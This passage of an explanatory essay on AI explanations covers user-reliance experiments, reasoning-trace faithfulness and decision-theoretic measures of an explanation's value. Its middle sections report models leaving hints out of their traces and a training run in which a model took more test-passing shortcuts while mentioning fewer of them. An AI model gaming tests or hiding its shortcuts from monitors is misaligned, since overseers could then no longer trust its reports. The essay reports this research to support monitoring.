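In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison for explanations within answers. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them correctly, but the researchers did not tell participants how accurate it was. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

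| What came with the answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| An explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Source links | 73% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, as in many of the earlier experiments. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what a useful display should do.

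Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at just under half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose naturally, and in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

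### Source links as an alternative

A link lets the user check an answer against something the model didn't write. In 2024, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people using ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until a source revealed the mistake. A longer explanation based on the same board size might only have made the answer more convincing.

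Follow-up requests to the chatbot didn't help much. When participants tried the questions a second time with requests such as "Explain step by step", they changed their answer in only three of 47 attempts. Across both rounds, they reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had started with a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases.

In the larger experiment, participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases that included links, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question, and most of them still accepted the wrong answer.

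Links also made people more confident in their final answer, even when Theta was wrong and even though most of them hadn't opened any. The conditions were favourable to links, because the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search engines often attached inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources didn't support.

Whether explanations or links are better depends on how often the model is right. If a model is right in a share a of cases and people react as they did to Theta, their accuracy is

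0.782a + 0.172(1 − a) with an explanation,

0.734a + 0.318(1 − a) with links.

Explanations alone and links alone work equally well when the model is right about 75% of the time. Above that point explanations do better, but only because they make people accept more of the model's answers. Showing both works better than explanations alone at every level of accuracy, and better than links alone once the model is right more than 57% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because people would probably react differently to a more accurate model or to easier questions. They suggest that a chatbot that already explains its answers should add links.

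### Whether the trace is faithful

Even careful readers may learn little about the model from a reasoning trace that leaves out what determined the answer. Nobody has a complete account of the model's reasoning to compare the trace with, but researchers can introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the trace mentions it.

This is the idea behind the hint test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change. They then read the trace to see whether it mentions the hint, and calculate

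faithfulness = traces that mention the hint / answers that changed to match the hint.

Some answers would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. A careful test has to allow for this.

In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model used it, compared with 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newer models have replaced both, and the test covers only one kind of influence. A model can use a hint without working anything out in writing, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation to reach the answer. The 25% score therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of a trace is invented.

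Evidence from 2026 shows that training can make traces less informative. A shortcut is a way for a model to score well in training without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem they were meant to check. In a small training run at Google, a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to discussing them in the trace. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

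If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the rise in those signs, the number it didn't mention would have grown from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged progress by the language in the traces would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the trace, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google didn't use the run for any released model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) present it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

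Future traces may also cover less of the reasoning. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth to reason partly outside the usual step-by-step sequence. Even a full trace from such a model could omit some of the reasoning that produced the answer.

### Monitors and people with a task to finish

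An incomplete trace can still be valuable to someone who monitors a model. Anthropic calls traces a boon for safety researchers, who can search them for signs of bad behaviour. At the end of Google's training run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. A monitor who reads many traces doesn't need every one to be revealing. If each trace has a 25% chance of exposing a fault, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n traces exposes it is

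1 − 0.75ⁿ,

which is 94% for ten traces. A user who reads only the trace for their own question has a 25% chance. The monitor loses this advantage if the model consistently omits the same kind of fault, because more traces would then contain the same gap.

Users can often manage with displayed reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, because they can check a proof or calculation whether or not the model used it. A short proof or calculation in the answer may be more useful to them than a long record of false starts.

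Faithfulness matters more to users when the question calls for judgement. Suppose a physician tells a chatbot that a shadow on an X-ray is probably an old scar and asks whether it agrees. The chatbot says yes and lists features typical of scars. If it agreed because of the physician's suggestion, but the trace omits this, the physician may mistake the reply for an independent second opinion. Asking what the shadow is without suggesting an answer would be a better safeguard than reading the trace.

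The needs of monitors and users can also conflict. If a company trained its model to write traces that customers like, the model could learn to omit whatever customers dislike, much as the penalty in Google's run taught the model not to mention its shortcuts. Showing users a separate summary avoids this, because the company can edit the summary and leave the trace alone. However, the summary may omit something the trace mentioned.

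### What would show that a display helps

A convincing test would compare all of these displays using the same model, which Fernandes and colleagues could not do. One group would work without AI, and the others would see the answer alone or with a trace, a summary, an explanation or links. Some participants would see the extra material automatically, while others would have to open it, as ChatGPT users do.

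As with other explanations, the reasoning is worth showing only if it helps people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, and by enough to justify the time they spend reading. Greater trust or enjoyment wouldn't count, since summaries increased both without improving anyone's score. The researchers should also record which mistakes a careful reader could have caught. A reader can see an arithmetic slip in the trace, but may need a source to spot a false assumption about a Go board, and may find no sign in either that the user's own suggestion influenced the answer.

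Such a test becomes harder to run as models improve. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a group of 300 people who answer ten questions each will see only 150 wrong answers. If two groups of that size differed by ten percentage points in the share of wrong answers they rejected, the difference could still be due to chance. Researchers can include more wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did, but participants may then become more suspicious than they would be of a chatbot that is nearly always right.

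## How to decide which information is worth presenting

Experiments with users take time and money, so a designer can't test every trace, link, heatmap and warning that a product might display. Guo and colleagues propose a calculation that narrows the choice beforehand. It comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, and it measures an explanation's value only by how much it improves a decision. The designer must therefore first specify the decision.

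### Calculating what information is worth

The actions are what the user can do, and the states are the ways the world might be. A utility function scores each combination of action and state. The signals are everything the user can see before acting, such as the patient's record, the model's output and any explanation. The designer also needs data on how often each signal occurs with each state.

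The value of information is how much better the best available decision becomes, on average, once the user knows something. Let u(a, s) be the score for action a in state s. A user with no signal can do no better than pick one action for everybody, which gives

R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

A user with a signal V can pick the best action for each result v that the signal might show. The average score is then

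R(V) = Eᵥ[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V = v]],

and the value of V is R(V) − R(∅).

In the paper's version of the biopsy decision, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount in between. Suppose that amount is 0.5 and 30% of patients have the disease. A biopsy is then the better choice when a patient is more likely than not to have the disease. Biopsying everyone would score 0.3 on average and biopsying no one would score 0.5, so without further information the physician should biopsy no one.

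Now add a model that flags 40% of patients. Of those it flags, 60% are ill, compared with 10% of the rest. The physician should biopsy the flagged patients, and the average score rises to

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54.

The designer could also add a heatmap. Suppose a physician who reads it well changes their estimate of the probability of disease in a flagged patient from 60% to either 55% or 65%. Both figures are above 50%, so the physician orders the same biopsies as before and the heatmap adds nothing to the score.

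The designer could instead add a note about the X-ray machines. Half of all flags come from portable machines, and only 30% of those are right, compared with 90% of the others. A physician who knows this will stop ordering biopsies for patients flagged on portable machines, and the score becomes

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58.

| What the physician knows | Best decision | Average score |
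|---|---|---|
| Only that 30% of patients are ill | Biopsy no one | 0.50 |
| The model's flag | Biopsy everyone flagged | 0.54 |
| The flag and the heatmap | Biopsy everyone flagged | 0.54 |
| The flag and the note about machines | Biopsy those flagged on other machines | 0.58 |

Among 100 patients, the note spares 14 healthy people a biopsy but leaves six ill people without one. This counts as an improvement because these scores give equal weight to a needless biopsy and a missed disease.

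The designer should subtract the effort of reading from the benefit. If reading the note takes effort c and the screen shows it for every patient, the net benefit is 0.04 − c. If the screen shows it only for flags from portable machines, which cover a fifth of patients, the net benefit is 0.04 − 0.2c. The note would then be worth showing at up to five times the reading effort, because physicians would see it only when it changed what they did. The heatmap isn't worth any reading time in this example.

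A developer who knows about the portable machines could also correct the model so that it no longer flags those patients. This would achieve the same 0.58 without anyone having to read a note. The note belongs on the screen only if the developer can't make the correction, or if the hospital finds the problem first.

### What an ideal reasoner already knows

The formula for R(V) describes an ideal reasoner, who knows how often every signal occurs with every state and always chooses the best action. Proposition 1 in the paper establishes that this reasoner gains nothing from the most common kind of explanation, one that a program computes from the model's inputs X and its output Ŷ. If Z is the explanation,

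R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The proof is short. Once the inputs and the output are fixed, so is the explanation, whether or not the patient is ill. Seeing it therefore can't change the probability of illness for someone who has already taken account of the inputs and output:

P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ).

Given the same probabilities, the reasoner chooses the same action and gets the same score. Guo and colleagues derive the result from a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. The theorem implies that processing a signal without further knowledge of the state can't make it more informative.

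The same reasoning applies to the model's output, since the model computes it from the inputs. An ideal reasoner who could see the X-ray would have no use for the model. So the proposition shows that heatmaps can help only people who fall short of this ideal, not that heatmaps are useless. A designer who proposes a heatmap should be able to say how its users fall short.

Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation may help people. Some people don't know what the inputs imply, and an explanation may help them see it. Others know but choose badly, perhaps in haste, and comparing the explanation with their own reasoning may help them judge whether the model is right. The note about portable machines is for the first group. If the record shows which machine took the image, an ideal reasoner already knows how often the model's flags are right, but a real physician may see the word "portable"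 every day without knowing that it matters.

The proposition doesn't cover information outside the model's inputs. An older X-ray that the model never received can improve even an ideal reasoner's decision, and so can a reliable source that a chatbot didn't use. The proposition also assumes that the user sees all the inputs. If the screen shows only a risk score, the physician may first learn about the patient's blood pressure from an explanation that mentions it.

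Guo and colleagues also use this analysis to argue that Fok and Weld's claim, that an explanation must let people verify the answer, holds only for people who know nothing about how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related. These people can't judge the model's answer or its reasons, so the explanation has to include direct evidence about the state, such as the probability that the answer is right. Most physicians know more than that. A physician can't tell from the line "asthma: lowers risk" whether a patient will survive pneumonia, but the line is a good reason to distrust the score. A physician who reads the note about machines can't verify a diagnosis from it either, because three in ten flags from portable machines are right, but the note doubles the benefit of having the model.

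The argument shows that explanations can help without verification, but not that they usually do. The experiments Fok and Weld reviewed still give reason not to assume that users have the right knowledge to combine with an explanation.

### Three measures

Guo and colleagues define three measures of an explanation's value. In the formulas, H is the judgement people make without the explanation, and B is the average score real people achieve.

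| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | The most an ideal reasoner could gain from the facts of each case |
| Human-complementary value | R(H, X) − R(H) | The most those facts could add to what people's judgements already reflect |
| Behavioural value | B with the explanation − B without it | What real people gain from the explanation |

In the biopsy example, the facts of each case are the flag and the type of machine, and their theoretic value is 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08. If physicians already biopsy everyone with a flag, their decisions reflect half of this value, and the human-complementary value is the remaining 0.04. If they have learned from experience to ignore flags from portable machines, the human-complementary value is zero, because they already act on the information in the note.

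The behavioural value depends on what physicians do with the note. If they had been biopsying every flagged patient and now follow the note for half of those flagged on portable machines, their score rises from 0.54 to 0.56. The behavioural value is 0.02, half of what was possible. The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value. Physicians who biopsied every patient would score 0.30, so a display that just persuaded them to follow the flags would raise their score by 0.24, three times the theoretic value.

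Guo and colleagues calculated the first two measures for estimates of house prices. Knowing when a house was built, how many bedrooms it had and what it was made of reduced an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. When the reasoner already had people's own price estimates, adding these facts reduced the error by only 9 points. People's estimates therefore already reflected much of the useful information in these facts.

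In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the paper, recommends that researchers first check that the theoretic value is high, then that the human-complementary value is high, and only then run an experiment. Afterwards they should compare the behavioural value with the other two. Without these steps, an experiment that finds no effect is hard to interpret, because the explanation may have been bad or there may have been nothing to gain.

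However, a designer can't use the first two measures to choose between two heatmaps. As Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, the ceiling depends on the task, so it is the same for every explanation computed from the same inputs. The calculation can rule out tasks on which no heatmap could help, and it can identify facts that people aren't using. Choosing between two ways of presenting those facts requires an experiment, or at least a realistic model of the reader. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses such a model for directions on a map, scoring each explanation by simulating how a partly informed listener would act on it. Explanations that included instructions led to shorter routes than those that didn't.

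Real readers can also do worse with a true explanation than without one. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), when an explanation didn't cover what people wanted to know, they rarely concluded that the information was missing. Instead, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked. One participant reasoned that if a feature had to increase to change the result, it must have counted against the result before. Similarly, if the loan applicant in the earlier example is told that a higher income would have got her the loan, she could conclude that her income had lowered her score, when it had added 40 of her 52 points.

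Hullman also warns about experiments that score people by a different rule from the one they were given. Suppose researchers tell physicians to avoid missing cancers, then count their correct decisions. A physician who sensibly orders biopsies at a 30% risk will look careless, since seven in ten of those biopsies will find no cancer and count as mistakes.

### Applying the measures to experiments

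Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from Lai and Tan's experiments on fake hotel reviews and Bansal and colleagues' experiments on the sentiment of reviews. For fake reviews, heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 0.10, similar examples by 0.08 and random heatmaps by 0.07. On the sentiment tasks, explanations hardly changed accuracy.

The difference has a lot to do with how much people could improve. On hotel reviews, people who saw only the model's answers were 25 percentage points less accurate than the model, so they could improve by at least that much. On beer reviews, people who saw the model's answer and confidence were already right 89% of the time, so they could improve by at most 11 points. The lack of improvement from explanations on beer reviews is therefore weaker evidence against them than it seems.

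A positive behavioural value isn't enough to justify presenting information either. Random heatmaps produced about two-thirds as much gain as real ones, presumably by persuading people to follow the model. Designers who test an explanation should also test a meaningless version, much as drug trials include a placebo.

The ceiling is an estimate, and it can be a poor one when the inputs are complicated. No two reviews or X-rays are identical, so a program that looked up each one in the data would find a single case and appear to predict the answer with certainty. Guo and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar cases and accepting only groupings that work about as well on data held back for testing. But people in an experiment see the whole X-ray, so they may notice something the grouping discarded and could then do better than the estimated ceiling. The researchers therefore recommend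 showing people the simplified signals, although this would make the experiment less like real hospital work.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the human-complementary measure to choose what to show. It analyses the judgements of 5,524 people on whether videos were genuine. An AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgements about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only 30%. People were also underusing one clue, a flickering face, which would have added more to their judgements than to the AI's, so a designer could tell users to look for it.

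The same researchers applied the measure to chest X-rays, where the models had to predict the results of blood tests for heart trouble. All five models they tried contained information missing from radiologists' reports, and vice versa. The calculation assumes that whatever people know shows up in their judgements. But radiologists don't write reports to predict blood test results, so they may leave out things they noticed, and the measure may therefore overstate how much the models could add.

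Guo, Wu and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Everyone saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six facts and the other only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The first AI should still have been more useful, because its predictions drew on information that people couldn't use themselves.

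Some participants also saw a SHAP breakdown of the prediction by feature. Others saw the same breakdown with highlights on the features that contributed most to what the prediction could add to people's own estimates. Calculating these highlights required estimates that other people had made earlier on the same task.

With the better-informed AI, people reduced their error by 5.96 percentage points with no explanation, 5.88 with SHAP, and 6.94 with SHAP plus highlights of what they had missed. SHAP alone didn't help, but adding the highlights helped a little. With the other AI, people who saw the highlights reduced their error by only 5.31 points. The published average for that AI was 5.96, which implies an average of about 6.3 for its other two groups if all three groups were weighted equally. So the highlights may have done harm where the AI had little to add.

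The researchers designed the task so that the AI would have information that people didn't, and they present it as a proof of concept. In a hospital, they would first have to find out what physicians miss. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a related point about choosing models. A rising benchmark score shows that a model's output is worth more on its own, but what matters to someone who uses the model as an adviser is the output's value combined with what they already know.

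### Starting from users' questions

The calculation can only compare information that a designer has thought of. Another approach is to ask people what they want to know. In interviews for their question bank, Liao and colleagues collected 170 questions that designers at IBM attributed to users. The bank's nine categories covered 124 of these. Another 22 concerned only one product, and the remaining 24 included questions about how the system would change over time and what its terms meant.

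The designers often ranked questions about why the AI gave a result at the top and repeatedly ranked questions about its performance at the bottom. In the biopsy example, the note about portable machines, which concerns performance, is more useful than the heatmap, which is meant to explain the result but adds nothing. This only partly conflicts with the designers' views. They disliked bare accuracy figures because users found them hard to interpret or act on, but many thought the point of describing performance was to help users understand the AI's limits, as the note does.

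One designer in the interviews worked on software that predicts late deliveries. Its users needed to know why a delivery would be late because the reason determined what they did next. They could do little about a storm, but they might solve a smaller problem with a phone call. A designer who had listed only "accept the prediction" and "reject the prediction" as actions would have calculated that knowing the reason was worth very little. Users' questions, such as "why?", can correct the list of actions before the designer calculates what information is worth.

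*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turned the bank into a method in which users' questions guide the choice of explanation technique, the design and the evaluation. It demonstrated the method on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. But the bank's questions came from the research literature and designers. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tried the bank with people who were using an AI system and repeatedly found needs that it didn't include.

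Designers can also collect questions before a product exists. Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026), in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, gave 13 employees of a German company step-by-step descriptions of what a user does and how the software responds in two workplace programs, Microsoft Teams and a program for designing electrical grids. The employees noted 153 places where they would want something explained. Of these needs, 67 concerned the system's behaviour, 52 how to operate it and 23 the meaning of terms or other specialist knowledge. The grid program, which was new to the company, accounted for 105 needs and Teams for 48.

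Each participant produced about 12 needs in roughly 45 minutes. Burgath and colleagues compare this with earlier research in which interviews produced about 12 per person in 34 minutes, focus groups produced five to ten in about an hour, and an online survey produced about two. Interviews are faster but require an interviewer. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025) compared interviews with focus groups and a survey of 188 people, and also found interviews the most efficient. The survey collected the most needs overall, but many were duplicates.

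None of these counts shows which needs matter. The employees were told to look for things to explain, and Burgath and colleagues have yet to test whether the same needs arise when people use the software. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) describes a "why-not mentality", in which people accept an explanation when offered one, whether or not they need it. One remedy is to make explanations available everywhere in a program and record which ones people open, though this still measures only what people want rather than what they need.

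The two approaches work best in sequence, starting with interviews. These can show what users are trying to do, which actions they can take and what puzzles them. Designers can then use the calculation to remove any information that wouldn't change an action, and test what remains in an experiment. If they start with the calculation, they may get an exact answer about a decision that no user faces.

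### What the calculation leaves out

The scores are the most doubtful part of the biopsy example. Let k be the score for leaving a patient alone, so that a biopsy is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above k. The note about machines is then worth

0.2 × (k − 0.3) if k is between 0.3 and 0.6,

0.2 × (0.9 − k) if k is between 0.6 and 0.9,

and nothing otherwise. With k = 0.5 this gives 0.04, as before. But most biopsies in breast cancer screening find nothing malignant, so physicians there must often order them at a probability well below 50%. If they would do so at 20%, they should biopsy patients flagged on portable machines too, and the note is worthless.

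Even experts in decision theory can choose odd scores. In an earlier version of their paper, Guo and colleagues scored a needless biopsy at −100, leaving a patient alone at −10, and a biopsy that finds disease at 0. A physician using those scores would order a biopsy only if the probability of disease was above 90%.

The paper partly solves this problem by calculating the value of information at every threshold. If one piece of information is worth at least as much as another at all of them, it is the better choice whatever the scores. The heatmap has value only at thresholds between 55% and 65%, where it is worth at most 0.01 and the note is worth at least 0.05. A designer with room for only one of them can therefore choose the note without knowing how bad physicians consider a needless biopsy. To decide whether to show either, the designer still needs some idea of the threshold.

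Curiosity is harder to include, because information that changes no action has no value in the basic calculation. Hullman answers that stating a belief can count as an action. If physicians report a probability d, and s is 1 for patients who are ill and 0 for the others, researchers can score the reports by 1 − (d − s)², which gives honest reports the highest expected score. For flagged patients, the heatmap raises the expected score from 0.76 to 0.7625, and the note raises it to 0.85. This method gives some credit to any information that makes people's beliefs about the world more accurate. It covers the wish to understand how the model works only if researchers also ask about that and decide how much the answers should count.

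Readers of Hullman's blog post raised objections about what people are owed. One imagined an AI adviser that correctly warns a student that she would probably regret studying physics. If she learned that the reason was the department's mistreatment of women, she might enrol out of indignation. Measured by regret, the explanation would have made her decision worse, but she may care about more than avoiding regret. The same reader argued that subjecting someone to an unexplained decision is disrespectful, and that an explanation might lessen the disrespect. Hullman agreed that an account of explanations should cover cases where the decision problem omits something that matters, but the paper leaves such cases to future work.

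A designer could include some of this by changing the scores. Another reader pointed out that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use a more accurate program that gives no reasons. The designer can account for this by including the choice to use the program among the actions. Respect is harder to include. For a refused loan applicant, the designer could calculate the value of an explanation as the chance of a successful complaint times what the loan is worth to her. An applicant with no chance of success would then have no claim to reasons, but the right to an explanation in European law doesn't depend on whether a complaint would succeed. It is better to treat such duties as requirements and use the calculation for the remaining screen space.

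A test can easily miss rare disasters. A fault that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 patients, and the calculation would then put the value of a warning about it at zero. If the warning would prevent a loss of 1,000 points each time the fault occurred, its true value would be 0.1 per patient, more than twice that of the note about machines. The test can't supply the probability or the loss, so the designer has to rely on judgement about what could go wrong.

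More data wouldn't help if the records measure the wrong thing. An ideal reasoner who learned from the pneumonia records would have made the same mistake about asthma as the models did. If an explanation had led physicians to override the low scores for asthmatics, its value calculated from those records would have been negative, although it could have saved lives. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that past data may be a poor guide for some decisions. The calculation, like the tests, misses the faults that worried Doshi-Velez and Kim, so somebody still has to read the model's reasons and judge whether they make sense.
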